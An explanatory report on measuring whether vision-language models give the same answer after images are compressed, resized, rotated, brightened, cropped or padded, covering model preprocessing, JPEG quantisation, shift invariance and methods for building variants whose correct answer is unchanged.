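# Testing whether image models keep their answers under compression, resizing, rotation, brightness change, cropping and padding

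## What does it mean for an image model's answer to be stable?

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text, such as an answer to a question about the image. Suppose someone photographs two monarch butterflies on a flower and asks such a model, "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" The model answers "yes". The person then makes five copies of the photograph, saving one as a JPEG, the usual compressed format for photographs, shrinking one to 90% of its width and height, rotating one by a few degrees, darkening one slightly, and adding a narrow blank border to one. Both butterflies are plainly visible in every copy, so the right answer is still "yes". The model's answer is stable under these changes if the model answers "yes" for all five copies.

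The butterfly question comes from a test in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025). Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a freely downloadable model, first answered "yes". The researchers then shifted the picture two pixels to the left, so that the thin strip pushed off the left edge reappeared on the right, and the model answered "no". The shift is barely visible. Other small shifts often changed the answer too.

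Visual question answering is the task of answering a question about an image. A transformation is a defined change to an image, such as saving it as JPEG at quality 50 or adding a 16-pixel border. The clean image is the picture before any transformation, and a variant is one transformed copy of it. A flip is a change in the model's answer between the clean image and a variant, whether or not either answer is correct. A transformation is answer-preserving if it leaves the correct answer to a given question unchanged. This depends on the question, since a tilt that cannot affect the answer to "Is there an elephant in the room?" may well affect the answer to a question about what is on the left.

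An answer is stable only over a particular set of variants. Rosenfeld and colleagues made 27 variants of each image and counted the image as visually stable only if the model gave the same answer on the clean image and all 27 variants. This standard is demanding, and adding variants can lower the share of images that meet it but never raise it. Two studies may therefore report different shares of stable images simply because they tested different numbers of variants.

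Many models generate words partly at random, so the same file and question can produce "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. Rosenfeld and colleagues switched this randomness off for most of their runs. Where a tester can't do that, it makes sense to submit the clean image several times and measure how often the answer changes (the repeat-run flip rate) before attributing any change to a border or compression setting.

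### How sure the model was

A flip is more surprising when the model is nearly certain of both answers than when it barely favors either. The butterfly case was closer to the nearly certain kind. Rosenfeld and colleagues tracked the probability of the answer across shifts and saw large swings rather than small changes around one half. From here on, a confident reversal means a flip in which the model gives two contradictory answers, each with confidence above a stated threshold.

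That definition depends on what counts as confidence, and there are several candidates. The most direct is token probability. A model writes its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, worked with multiple-choice questions and read off the log-probability of each option label. They then rescaled these values so that the options' probabilities add up to one:

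p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

where z(k) is the log-probability of option k and the sum runs over all the options. With two options, log-probabilities of −0.2 for "yes" and −1.8 for "no" become 0.83 and 0.17.

Another way is to leave the randomness on, ask the same question many times, and take the share of runs that agree. This takes one model call per run. The tester can also ask the model to write a percentage next to its answer, which takes little extra computation, though some models rarely include one. Neither method needs access to the model's probabilities.

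These methods measure different things. Dang and colleagues found that a model may state high confidence in an option to which it gave a low token probability. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) asked a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, to name the dish in 100 food photographs, first clean and then under 18 combinations of degradation and severity. The model's stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, including a severe darkening under which only 22% of its answers were right. To compare how well stated confidence and token probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones, Ferdous computed the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. After the harshest downscaling and re-enlarging, stated confidence scored 0.50 and token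 probability 0.95. The model made only about eight mistakes in that condition, so these figures are imprecise, though the gap between them is wide. Under the severe darkening, token probability also did poorly (0.62, with an uncertainty range that includes chance). Ferdous could rarely get a stated percentage from a second small model, SmolVLM. In a short pilot, the best of three prompt wordings produced a usable number in only one of five attempts.

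It is unclear whether token probability is the better measure of confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), a study of text-only models, reviews earlier comparisons with conflicting results and adds that which measure does better can depend on how the comparison is set up, even when the answers are identical. A claim that a model confidently reversed its answer is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which confidence measure the tester used and where the threshold was.

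### Accuracy, sameness and resistance to attack

People use the word "robustness" for at least three properties, and Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, remark that it has no agreed definition. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separated the three cleanly. They wrote about image classifiers, which choose a label for a picture, but their definitions carry over if one holds the question fixed. Let x be an image, y the correct answer, f(x) the model's answer, and c an everyday change drawn at random. Then, in slightly simplified form:

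- Accuracy on altered images is the probability that f(c(x)) = y.
- Sameness of answer is the probability that f(c(x)) = f(x).
- Resistance to attack is the lowest accuracy that remains when someone who knows the model may add any disturbance δ below a fixed size, so that the model has to get f(x + δ) = y.

The formula for sameness does not include the correct answer y, so it measures whether answers change, regardless of whether they are right. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 yes/no questions right on clean images and 80 right again after the images are darkened. Ten answers may have gone from right to wrong and ten others from wrong to right, in which case a fifth of the answers flipped while accuracy stayed the same. Conversely, a model that says "yes" to everything never flips but is useless. Stability is worth having only alongside accuracy, and the two have to be measured separately.

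Unlike everyday changes, attacks are designed to make a model fail. One of the simplest, the fast gradient sign method, calculates whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would increase the model's error, then moves every pixel a small step in the harmful direction. The altered image can look unchanged to a person. An attacker without access to the model can often succeed by doing the calculation on a different model, because many of these alterations work on more than one. JPEG compression can also cause errors, but the software applies the same procedure whatever model will later read the file.

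Laugros and colleagues trained image classifiers to withstand either common changes, such as blur, rotation and brightness shifts, or adversarial ones, and concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. Their classifiers were small ResNet-family networks that sorted photographs into five classes of animal. These are very different from current vision-language models, so the result is only suggestive. Still, it would be unwise to treat a good score on everyday changes as a security result, or to infer from a successful attack that a blank border will change the answer.

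Rosenfeld and colleagues distinguish corrupting changes, such as noise and blur, which destroy some of the picture's content, from benign ones, such as padding or a shift of a few pixels, which leave practically all of it in place. Compression and darkening can be either, depending on the setting. Ferdous tested JPEG quality as low as 7 out of 100, a setting meant to cause visible damage. A changed answer is much harder to excuse at quality 90 than at quality 7.

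### Where the tests come from

Hendrycks and Dietterich also built the two test sets that much of the later work builds on. Both start from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 labelled classes. For ImageNet-C, they applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog, brightness change, pixelation and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity each, giving 75 altered versions of the test photographs. They measured a classifier's error on each and divided it by the error of AlexNet, a network from 2012, so that hard corruptions like fog would not outweigh easy ones like brightness.

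ResNet-50, a later network than AlexNet, had an error rate of 23.9% on clean photographs, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. It also made fewer errors on corrupted photographs, but corruption raised both networks' error rates by about the same amount. The improvement on corrupted photographs therefore came mostly from better accuracy in general, rather than greater resistance to corruption.

ImageNet-P instead measures whether a classifier's label stays the same. Hendrycks and Dietterich turned each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames, each slightly different from the last. In one sequence the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame; in others it rotates, brightens or changes scale. Their flip probability is how often the label changes from one frame to the next. For the noise sequences, they compared each frame with the clean photograph, and this report defines a flip the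 same way. They were surprised by how often the labels changed, even though no adversary had chosen the frames.

Neither set lists cropping or adding a blank border among its changes, and Laugros and colleagues complained that ImageNet-C includes three kinds of noise and four of blur but no rotation, translation or occlusion. Classifiers also aren't asked questions, so the sets hardly address the problem that a change can matter to one question and not to another. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024) applied the ImageNet-C approach to question answering, with 14 corruptions and six models, two of which were large language models with image input.

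The idea also comes from software engineering. Testers normally check a program by comparing its output with the right output, but they have long faced the problem that the right output may be unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain. People who label thousands of images by hand face a similar problem. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, uses the usual name for this, the oracle problem. An oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct.

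In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way to find errors in a program without knowing the correct output. Metamorphic testing checks a relation that must hold between the outputs for related inputs. For example, it is hard to check that a program has found the shortest route between two points in a large network. But if the network's links run in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A, so a tester can run the program again with the endpoints swapped. If it returns 34 one way and 31 the other, it contains an error. The method's weakness is that a program that returns the same wrong distance both ways will pass.

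Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought the idea to language models with a testing method called CheckList. An invariance test in CheckList alters the input in a way that should not matter and expects the same output. For example, swapping one place name for another in a tweet about an airline should not change the model's rating of how positive the tweet is. A directional expectation test alters the input in a way that should matter and specifies how the output should respond. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make its rating more positive. Neither test needs a person to label the tweets first. Google's commercial sentiment-rating product failed the place-name test in 20.8% of cases and the test with added negative phrases in 34.6%.

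Both kinds of test also apply to pictures. Re-saving the butterfly photograph is an invariance test, while cropping out one butterfly is a directional test because the answer should change from "yes" to "no". These tests need fewer labels, which is useful where labelled pictures are rare, as they are under water. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) reports that a small number of transformations was enough to cause wrong predictions by two vision-language models in that setting.

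The test works only if the alteration leaves the right answer unchanged, so Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) stress in *VLTest* that a changed output is not by itself a failure. They had another vision-language model judge every apparent failure in their own tests, and it confirmed 81.7% of them. They edited image content with a generative model and reworded the questions, which is more intrusive than re-saving an image, so the share of false alarms should be lower for a thin border or mild compression.

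### Who changes the picture

In ordinary use, software applies these transformations without the user intending it. In *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) uploaded 60,000 images to each of Facebook, X and Telegram, then downloaded them to see how each platform had changed them. X re-compressed images at JPEG quality 87, Telegram at 85, and Facebook at 61 to 92 depending on the image. Facebook also shrank images wider than 720 pixels to that width, X did the same at 1,200 pixels, and Telegram limited height to 800 pixels. X left images of up to 768 by 768 pixels unchanged.

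Such settings change. *ODDN* (2024), which relies on measurements from 2021, reports that Facebook shrinks pictures larger than 2,048 pixels and applies an additional filter that adapts to each image in ways outsiders find hard to reconstruct. The difference from the 720-pixel figure may reflect a change of policy or a different upload route. Either way, a test that copies one platform's settings covers only that platform at one point in time.

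Each time someone forwards an image, the platform processes it again. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), a benchmark for detecting AI-generated pictures, includes images sent through messaging and social platforms between two and six times. It also covers pictures that someone prints or displays on a screen and then captures again, which alters resolution and colour and can distort the geometry. Hand shake and poor indoor light also affect phone photos before they are shared or recaptured.

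A person asking a model about an image rarely notices that the image has been compressed. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, saving a typical photograph at JPEG quality 75 makes the file six to eight times smaller, and a viewer will not see the difference without zooming in. If the model's answer is unstable, someone who asks about the original photograph and a friend who asks the same question about a forwarded copy can get opposite answers, even though the two pictures look the same to them.

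## What do these changes do to the image before the model reads it?

Before a vision-language model reads an image, software decodes the file into a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The software may also have to turn the picture upright, because phones often save a photograph as the sensor captured it and add a tag recording how far to rotate it. If a program deletes the tag without rotating the pixels, the model receives the picture sideways. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a developer guide for the company's Claude models, lists orientation correction among the automatic steps. The models receive no metadata, according to a companion guide, *Vision*.

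Next, the software resizes the picture or cuts it into tiles, then divides the result into square patches, usually 14 or 16 pixels wide. The vision encoder, a neural network, turns each patch into a list of numbers that also depends on the other patches. A smaller network converts these lists into visual tokens, which have the same format as the tokens the language model uses for words. The language model processes the visual tokens together with the question and writes an answer. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this design for a family of open models from Alibaba, in which the smaller network merges each two-by-two group of patches into one token.

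Resizing happens after the tester alters the file, so it can add a second change. For many models, adding a border also shrinks the photograph inside it, because the bordered image is then resized.

### How models fit a picture to their input

The simplest encoders accept only one image size. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, pads each picture to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Dividing this into 14-pixel patches gives a 24 by 24 grid, or 576 visual tokens. Google's Gemma 3 uses 896 by 896 pixels and averages neighbouring patches to reduce 4,096 patches to 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token covers 56 by 56 pixels.

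Other models keep more detail by cutting a large picture into tiles and encoding each separately. InternVL3.5 uses one to twelve tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, according to the settings in *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), and turns each tile into 256 tokens. The models in *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) use up to twelve 384-pixel tiles in a grid that suits the picture's proportions, plus a thumbnail of the whole picture.

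In the native-resolution approach, the number of patches varies with the size of the picture. Meta's report *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a single resize that keeps the picture's proportions and fits it to a whole number of cells. Each cell is 28 by 28 pixels and becomes one visual token, up to 4,096 tokens. Qwen2.5-VL also uses 28-pixel cells, while Qwen3-VL uses 32-pixel ones. The formulas in *VTCBench* (2025) give 1,024 tokens for an 896-by-896 picture in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in Qwen3-VL.

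*Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) resized pictures to between 224 pixels and 8K and counted the visual tokens. The count changed little for InternVL models but grew substantially for Qwen models, so a resizing test changes the amount of visual input far more for Qwen.

Commercial services add their own rules for resizing and padding. Claude's cells are also 28 by 28 pixels. Anthropic shrinks a picture only if it exceeds a limit on its longer side or on its number of tokens. The limits are 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens on the standard tier, and 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens on the high-resolution tier, which covers Claude 4.7 and later models. The service then pads the bottom and right edges to the next multiple of 28 pixels. Developers can ask it to reject an oversized picture instead of shrinking it, so that testers don't miss a resize.

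OpenAI lets the developer choose a level of detail. In an example for GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a 6000-by-6000 picture becomes 2,500 patches at the "high" setting. At the "original" setting it would need 35,344 patches, which is over the limit of 30,000, so the service rejects it. These rules change between generations of models. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Resize parameter for gpt-4-vision-preview*, describes an older scheme that shrank a 1024-by-1024 picture to 768 by 768 and then split it into four tiles. A test report should therefore state the model's name, the detail setting and the date.

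### What a 50-pixel border changes

If an encoder takes a fixed input of 336 by 336 pixels, the software shrinks a 1000 by 1000 pixel photograph by multiplying every length by 336/1000 = 0.336, so an object 60 pixels wide becomes about 20 pixels wide. Adding a blank border of 50 pixels on each side makes the image 1100 pixels wide. The scale then falls to 336/1100 ≈ 0.305, and the same object becomes about 18 pixels wide.

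Everything in the photograph also moves towards the centre of the frame, with the largest movement near the edges. The left edge moves from pixel 0 to about pixel 15, just beyond the first column of patches. The outermost ring of patches, 92 of the 576, now contains almost only blank border, and the photograph fills the remaining 22 by 22 patches.

Suppose the 60-pixel object starts 100 pixels from the left edge. Without the border, it runs from about 33.6 to 53.8 on the encoder's scale, and the patch boundary at 42 cuts it about two-fifths of the way across. With the border, it runs from 45.8 to 64.1, and the boundary at 56 cuts it slightly past the middle. Nearly every patch changes in this way, although a person would see the same photograph in a frame.

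Cropping makes the object larger in the encoder's input. If the tester instead removes 50 pixels from each side, the image is 900 pixels wide and the object is about 22 pixels wide when it reaches the encoder.

Adding a border does not always shrink the picture. LLaVA-1.5 pads a photograph of 1200 by 800 pixels to 1200 by 1200 before resizing it. If a tester has already added 100 pixels at the top and bottom, the software adds less padding. As long as the software centres the picture and the two borders are the same colour, the encoder receives exactly the same input as it would without the tester's border.

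When software splits an image into tiles, adding a border can even enlarge the photograph inside it. Suppose the software considers all grids of up to twelve 448-pixel tiles, chooses the one whose proportions are closest to the picture's, and stretches the picture to fill it. For a photograph of 1000 by 700 pixels, the closest grid is three tiles by two. Adding a 50-pixel border on each side makes the file 1100 by 800, and the closest grid becomes four by three, which doubles the number of tiles from six to twelve. An object 60 pixels wide in the original photograph is then stretched to about 98 pixels, compared with about 81 without the border.

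Native-resolution input mostly avoids the change of scale, but the patch boundaries still move. Under Anthropic's rule, a 1000-by-1000 photograph needs 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens and keeps its size. With the 50-pixel border it needs 40 × 40 = 1,600, just over the standard tier's limit, so the software shrinks the file to 1092 by 1092, a reduction of less than 1%. On the high-resolution tier the file keeps its size, but the photograph starts 50 pixels in, which is one patch plus 22 pixels, so the patch boundaries cut it in new places. A 56-pixel border would move it by exactly two patches, and every patch wholly inside the photograph would hold the same pixels as before. A change in border width that is barely visible can therefore change how the photograph is divided, and a well-designed test needs controls that separate the effects of rescaling from those of padding.

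### What JPEG compression discards

JPEG makes files smaller by storing colour and fine detail less precisely. It first separates brightness from colour, then usually keeps one colour sample for every two-by-two group of pixels, because people notice blur much less in colour than in brightness. This step, called colour subsampling, can smear a thin red line on a grey background even at high quality settings.

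Next, the software divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed cosine-wave patterns, which range from a flat tone through gentle gradients to a fine checkerboard. The amount of each pattern in a block is that pattern's coefficient. This step, the discrete cosine transform, loses almost no information, since the software can rebuild the 64 pixels from the 64 coefficients.

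Most of the loss comes from quantisation. The software divides each coefficient by a step size, rounds the result to a whole number and stores that number. A program that opens the file multiplies it by the step again:

restored coefficient = step × round(coefficient / step).

Steps are generally larger for finer patterns, so many of the fine-detail coefficients become zero and take up almost no space.

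The quality setting controls the size of the steps. libjpeg, a widely used JPEG library, starts from a table of base steps and scales them by a percentage S. For a quality Q of 50 or more, S = 200 − 2Q, and for lower settings S = 5000/Q. The table below shows the results for a coefficient of 37 with a base step of 16.

| Quality | Scale S | Step | 37 / step, rounded | Restored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
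| 80 | 40% | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 50 | 100% | 16 | 2 | 32 |
| 20 | 250% | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| 10 | 500% | 80 | 0 | 0 |

The coefficient is closer to its true value at quality 20 than at quality 50 because 37 happens to be near a multiple of 40. Lower quality raises the largest possible error, which is half the step, but not the error in every coefficient. A model's answer could therefore change at quality 50 and change back at quality 20 even when the test is working correctly.

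JPEG quality numbers are not comparable across programs because the JPEG standard does not define them. The file stores the step sizes instead. At the same quality number, another program may use different base steps or a different scale, or may keep full colour resolution. Copying the step tables and colour subsampling from one of a platform's files is therefore a safer way to imitate its compression than copying a quality number.

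Saving a picture twice at the same settings usually does little extra damage, since most coefficients are already close to multiples of the rounding step. But if someone crops or resizes the picture between saves, the new blocks cover different pixels and the software rounds a new set of coefficients. Forwarded pictures can go through this several times. Anthropic warns that compression artefacts can harm a model's performance, especially after multiple passes, and that heavy compression can make text hard to read.

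How much JPEG damage reaches the vision encoder depends on the resize that follows. When software shrinks a 1000-pixel photograph to 336 pixels, each new pixel averages roughly nine old ones, which should even out much of the fine error. A native-resolution model skips this shrinking and receives all of the errors. Even so, *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) found that strong compression lowered models' accuracy much less than the worst resampling and geometric distortions did.

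### Resizing, rotation and brightness

The pixels of a resized picture rarely line up with the old ones, so software calculates each new value from several nearby old pixels, a process called interpolation. The bilinear method takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels, and the bicubic method uses sixteen. These methods work well for enlarging a picture, but when software shrinks one a lot, four pixels may be too few to represent the area each new pixel covers.

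Shrinking an image can turn detail too fine for the new pixel grid into a coarser pattern that was not in the original, an effect called aliasing. For example, if an image consists of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, and a program halves its width by keeping every second pixel, the result is solid black or solid white, depending on which pixel it keeps first. If the program averages neighbouring pixels before discarding any, the result is grey in both cases. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) shows the same effect in photographs, where direct subsampling left edges broken and blurring first prevented this.

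Resizing methods with the same name can give different results. When shrinking a picture, the bilinear method in the Python library Pillow averages over a wider area than OpenCV's default bilinear method. The same encoder can therefore receive different pixels from the same finely textured photograph, depending on which library the developer used.

Rotation also needs interpolation, except in steps of 90 degrees, because the turned pixels land between grid positions. Interpolation slightly blurs fine detail across the whole picture. Points further from the centre move more, and even a one-degree turn moves the middle of each edge of a 1000-by-1000-pixel photograph by almost 9 pixels.

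Rotation also leaves empty corners. If the software keeps the original frame, it cuts off the corners of the photograph and fills the gaps, often with black. It can instead enlarge the frame to fit the whole photograph. After a five-degree turn, a 1000-pixel square needs a frame about 1083 pixels wide, so a fixed-size encoder shrinks the contents almost as much as it would for the 50-pixel border. Cropping to the largest upright square without empty corners leaves an image about 923 pixels wide, so the contents end up larger. Two tests of "five-degree rotation" may therefore differ in scale, missing content and the amount of black they add. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Answer, Different Representations* that rotation, scaling and padding can all alter the balance of fine and coarse detail after the model's own resizing and interpolation.

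Brightness changes leave every object in the same patch, but they can destroy information. If a program multiplies every pixel value by 1.5, it has to clip any result above 255, the maximum, so all original values from 170 up become 255. Two parts of a cloud with values of 180 and 240 become the same white, and later darkening cannot separate them. Halving every value squeezes 256 levels into about 128, so some neighbouring shades merge. Encoders usually rescale pixel values before use, but typically with the same constants for every picture, so rescaling doesn't undo the change.

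### Why a one-pixel shift can matter

A network is shift-invariant if moving the picture does not change its output. It is shift-equivariant if moving the picture moves its internal responses by the same amount. Convolutional networks, which were the usual choice for image recognition before patch-based networks, might seem shift-equivariant by design. They slide the same small filter over every position in the picture, so a butterfly should produce the same response wherever it is.

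To save computation, most convolutional networks repeatedly subsample their responses, for example by keeping only every second one. This can change the output when the image shifts. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives an example with the row of values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max-pooling, a common operation, takes the larger value from each successive pair, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the row by one place changes the pairs, so the result is 1, 1, 1, 1 and the pattern is lost.

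Zhang's remedy was to blur the responses before discarding any of them, which also prevents aliasing when a photograph is resized. In the example, the two outputs become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are closer but still not equal. Adding the strongest of three blurs to ResNet-50 raised the share of shifted pairs that received the same label by 2.1 percentage points, while doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6 points. Blurring also improved accuracy, which is surprising because it discards detail.

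Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often shifting an image by one pixel changes the label a network gives it. They tested six pretrained networks on 1,000 photographs. In the first test, they shifted a crop within a larger photograph. In the second, they shrank the photograph and shifted it on a black background. For the three networks from the PyTorch library, the label changed in 6% to 7% of cases in the first test and 18% to 20% in the second. For one network from the Keras library, it changed in 29% of cases in the second test.

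The test on a black background resembles a border test, but Azulay and Weiss reduced the photograph's shorter side to 100 pixels, so the small size of the objects may have contributed as much as the black surround. They also found that training explains part of the problem. Developers train these networks on randomly shifted crops to teach them to ignore position, but this works only for pictures similar to the training photographs, and a small picture on a black background is unusual.

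Vision encoders that use patches have a coarser version of the subsampling problem. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) points out that cutting a picture into patches of any size is mathematically the same as applying a filter at regularly spaced pixels and skipping the positions in between. With 14-pixel patches, the filter is applied at every fourteenth pixel, so only one in 196 (14 × 14) whole-pixel shifts moves the content by a whole number of patches. Many of these encoders also add a code for each patch's absolute position, so even a shift by exactly one patch changes the numbers that enter the network. The two-pixel shift of the butterfly photograph moved every edge relative to Qwen2.5-VL's patch grid, but this alone does not prove that the grid caused the flip.

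Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested whether training on billions of pictures makes such shifts harmless. They used OpenCLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. They moved a 224-pixel crop by one pixel within a 256-pixel photograph, so that one column of pixels disappeared and a new one came into view, as when a camera turns slightly. To check whether the encoder's output had changed meaningfully, they used that output to find the most similar of 1,300 other pictures of the same kind of object.

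A random one-pixel shift changed which picture was retrieved in 18% of cases for OpenCLIP and 15% for DINOv2. For about 40% of photographs, at least one of the possible one-pixel shifts changed the picture retrieved. The label changed much less often, in about 6% of random shifts for OpenCLIP and 2% for DINOv2. An encoder's output can therefore change noticeably without altering the final decision, and these results don't measure how often a vision-language model would change its answer. They are still relevant because Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL use encoders from the SigLIP family, which learn from captioned pictures much as OpenCLIP does.

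Shifman and Weiss also showed that the type of shift matters. Some networks are guaranteed to give the same output when pixels leaving one side of the picture reappear on the other, as they did in the butterfly test. One such network failed the similar-picture test for about one photograph in ten when the shift brought in new pixels instead, so the guarantee does not extend to a moving camera, a crop or a border.

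In later work, Michaeli and Soudry redesigned the encoder itself, a patch-based network. They added filters against aliasing, removed the position codes and adapted the other parts that respond to shifts. Their larger version gave the same label after 99.5% of random wrap-around shifts, compared with 91.4% for the original. Its accuracy was almost the same (81.8% against 82.0%). It also did better on realistic shifts but needed more computation.

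Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, ran an unchanged network four times on each picture, moving the patch grid by half a patch horizontally, vertically or both, and averaged the results. On a task that labels every pixel of a street scene, this raised the score from 52.9 to 53.5 out of 100 and the time per picture from 21 to 88 milliseconds. Using sixteen grid positions raised the score only to 53.6. The gain is small, though the score measures accuracy rather than how often the output changes.

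## When should the answer stay the same, and when should it change?

Any change to a picture changes the right answer to some question about it, even if only a question about the colour of one pixel. For example, adding a black border can change the answer to "Is the top left corner black?" from "no" to "yes". A tester therefore has to decide for each picture, question and transformation whether the right answer stays the same.

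A model should be judged against the answer a careful person would give from the transformed image alone, because the model doesn't receive the original. A transformation can therefore change the right answer just by destroying the evidence for it. For example, if a program darkens a photo of a street at noon until it looks like night, a person given only the dark copy could not know that it was taken at noon.

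The table below applies this standard to six questions. In it, rotation keeps the whole photograph in the frame, and the border is equally wide on all sides.

| Question | JPEG compression | Shrinking | Rotation | Brightness change | Cropping | Border |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an elephant? | Same unless it is tiny | Same unless it is tiny | Same | Same unless it disappears into black or white | Becomes "no" if the crop removes every elephant | Same |
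| What colour is the car? | Same at ordinary settings | Same | Same | Can change, for example from grey to white | Same if enough of the car remains | Same |
| How many birds are there? | Same unless they are tiny | Distant birds can merge | Same | Same unless some disappear | Falls if the crop removes any bird | Same |
| Is the dog on the left? | Same | Same | Can change, and reverses at 180 degrees | Same | Can change, because the centre moves | Same |
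| What does the small sign say? | Can become unreadable | Can become unreadable | Same if still readable | Can become unreadable | Same if the whole sign remains | Same |
| Is it day or night? | Same | Same | Same | Can change | Can change if the crop removes the sky | Same |

Most of these entries are based on what each change does to the pixels, not on experiments, and many depend on how strong the change is. A five-degree tilt doesn't affect the answer to "Which way is the elephant facing?", but a quarter turn makes a left-facing elephant face up or down. Rotation can also change the answer to a question about the time of day if that answer depends on a clock. After a 30-degree clockwise turn, a clock without numerals that shows three o'clock reads almost exactly 4:05, unless something else in the picture reveals the tilt.

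Under this standard, the person judges the file that the tester sends. If the model's own resizing then makes the sign unreadable, the right answer stays the same, and a wrong answer counts as the system's error.

### Checking that a variant keeps the answer

The most direct check is to show people only the variant and ask them the question. *CARETS* (Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan, 2022) did something close to this with pictures in which software had hidden everything irrelevant to the question. The software kept the boxes around the objects the question mentioned and blurred the rest, painted it a flat colour or cropped it away. If the question was about an absent object, the software kept a random box, because the right answer is "no" whichever part of the picture is shown.

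Five paid workers answered each sampled question, with "ambiguous" as one of the options, and the majority's answer counted. The majority answer was the same for the original and the variant in 89% of pairs. The six models tested, all much older than today's, gave the same answer in 79% to 84%. Since people's answers also changed in some pairs, not every change in a model's answer is necessarily an error. Some of the pairs were probably unclear to begin with, or the edit affected the correct answer.

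Checking every variant by hand takes a lot of time. In *Towards Causal VQA*, Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019) used an image-editing network to erase objects from photographs, producing more than 100,000 edited test items. People checked only a sample of the items on which at least one of three models had changed its answer, since a bad edit there would look like a model failure. All three checkers accepted the expected answer for 91% of the 4,960 items in the sample. This method saves time, but if an edit changed the right answer and all three models kept the old one, nobody would check the item and the test would wrongly count it as a success.

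Agarwal and colleagues also excluded doubtful pairs before running any model:

- They kept a question only if all ten people who had originally answered it agreed.
- They erased an object only if neither the question nor the answer mentioned it. Software matched everyday words to object categories, so that "biker" or "she" counted as a mention of a person.
- They skipped objects whose largest instance covered 10% or more of the picture, because the network left visible distortions when it filled large gaps.
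- They skipped objects that overlapped too much with something the question did mention.

The first rule alone left about 218,000 of 658,000 questions. Strict exclusion makes a changed answer easier to interpret, but the results then apply only to clear questions, which models may answer most consistently.

Software can also sort questions by whether their answers depend on a given transformation. Rosenfeld and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, do this for rotation. Their prompt listed three kinds that do: questions about position relative to the edges or centre of the picture, about the direction in which something faces or moves, and about order, such as which object is leftmost. It excluded questions about colours and about relations within the scene, such as whether a cup is on a table. As expected, rotation changed the answers to rotation-dependent questions more often,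 though it changed many of the others too.

This kind of sorting needs spot checks. One question that Claude classed as rotation-dependent is whether a mural shows a woman with her right arm outstretched. Rotating a picture does not turn a right arm into a left one, although mirroring it does, so the question seems to be in the wrong group. The answer can also depend on the angle of rotation, which a single label per question doesn't capture. The answer to "Is the squirrel climbing up?" usually stays the same after a 30-degree tilt but not after a half turn.

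For crops, a program can compare the edges of the crop with the location of the target, so testers don't have to rely on the wording of the question alone. Rosenfeld and colleagues cropped up to 16 pixels from each side and assumed that this almost never removed anything necessary. That assumption is reasonable for photographs of ordinary size, but unsafe for larger crops or for text near an edge.

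### Building two crops from one bounding box

A bounding box is the smallest upright rectangle around an object. A tester can use the target's bounding box to make two crops of the same size, one that keeps the target and one that removes it. Comparing the model's answers on the two crops separates the effect of losing the target from the effect of cropping itself.

For example, a photograph might be 1000 pixels wide and 800 tall, with an elephant in a box that runs from 600 to 760 pixels across and from 300 to 460 down. The target-keeping and target-removing crops can both be 560 pixels wide and 600 tall, which is 42% of the picture's area, and both can run from 100 to 700 down. The target-keeping crop runs from 400 to 960 across. The target-removing crop runs from 0 to 560, stopping 40 pixels short of the elephant's box in case the box is slightly too tight.

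To sort crops automatically, a program can calculate the share of the target that each one contains:

r = area of the box inside the crop / total area of the box.

A target-keeping crop contains the whole target (r = 1), and a target-removing crop contains none of it (r = 0). The tester discards crops that contain only part of the target. If only an elephant's ear and part of its trunk remain, some people will recognise the elephant and others will not, so neither "yes" nor "no" is a safe expected answer.

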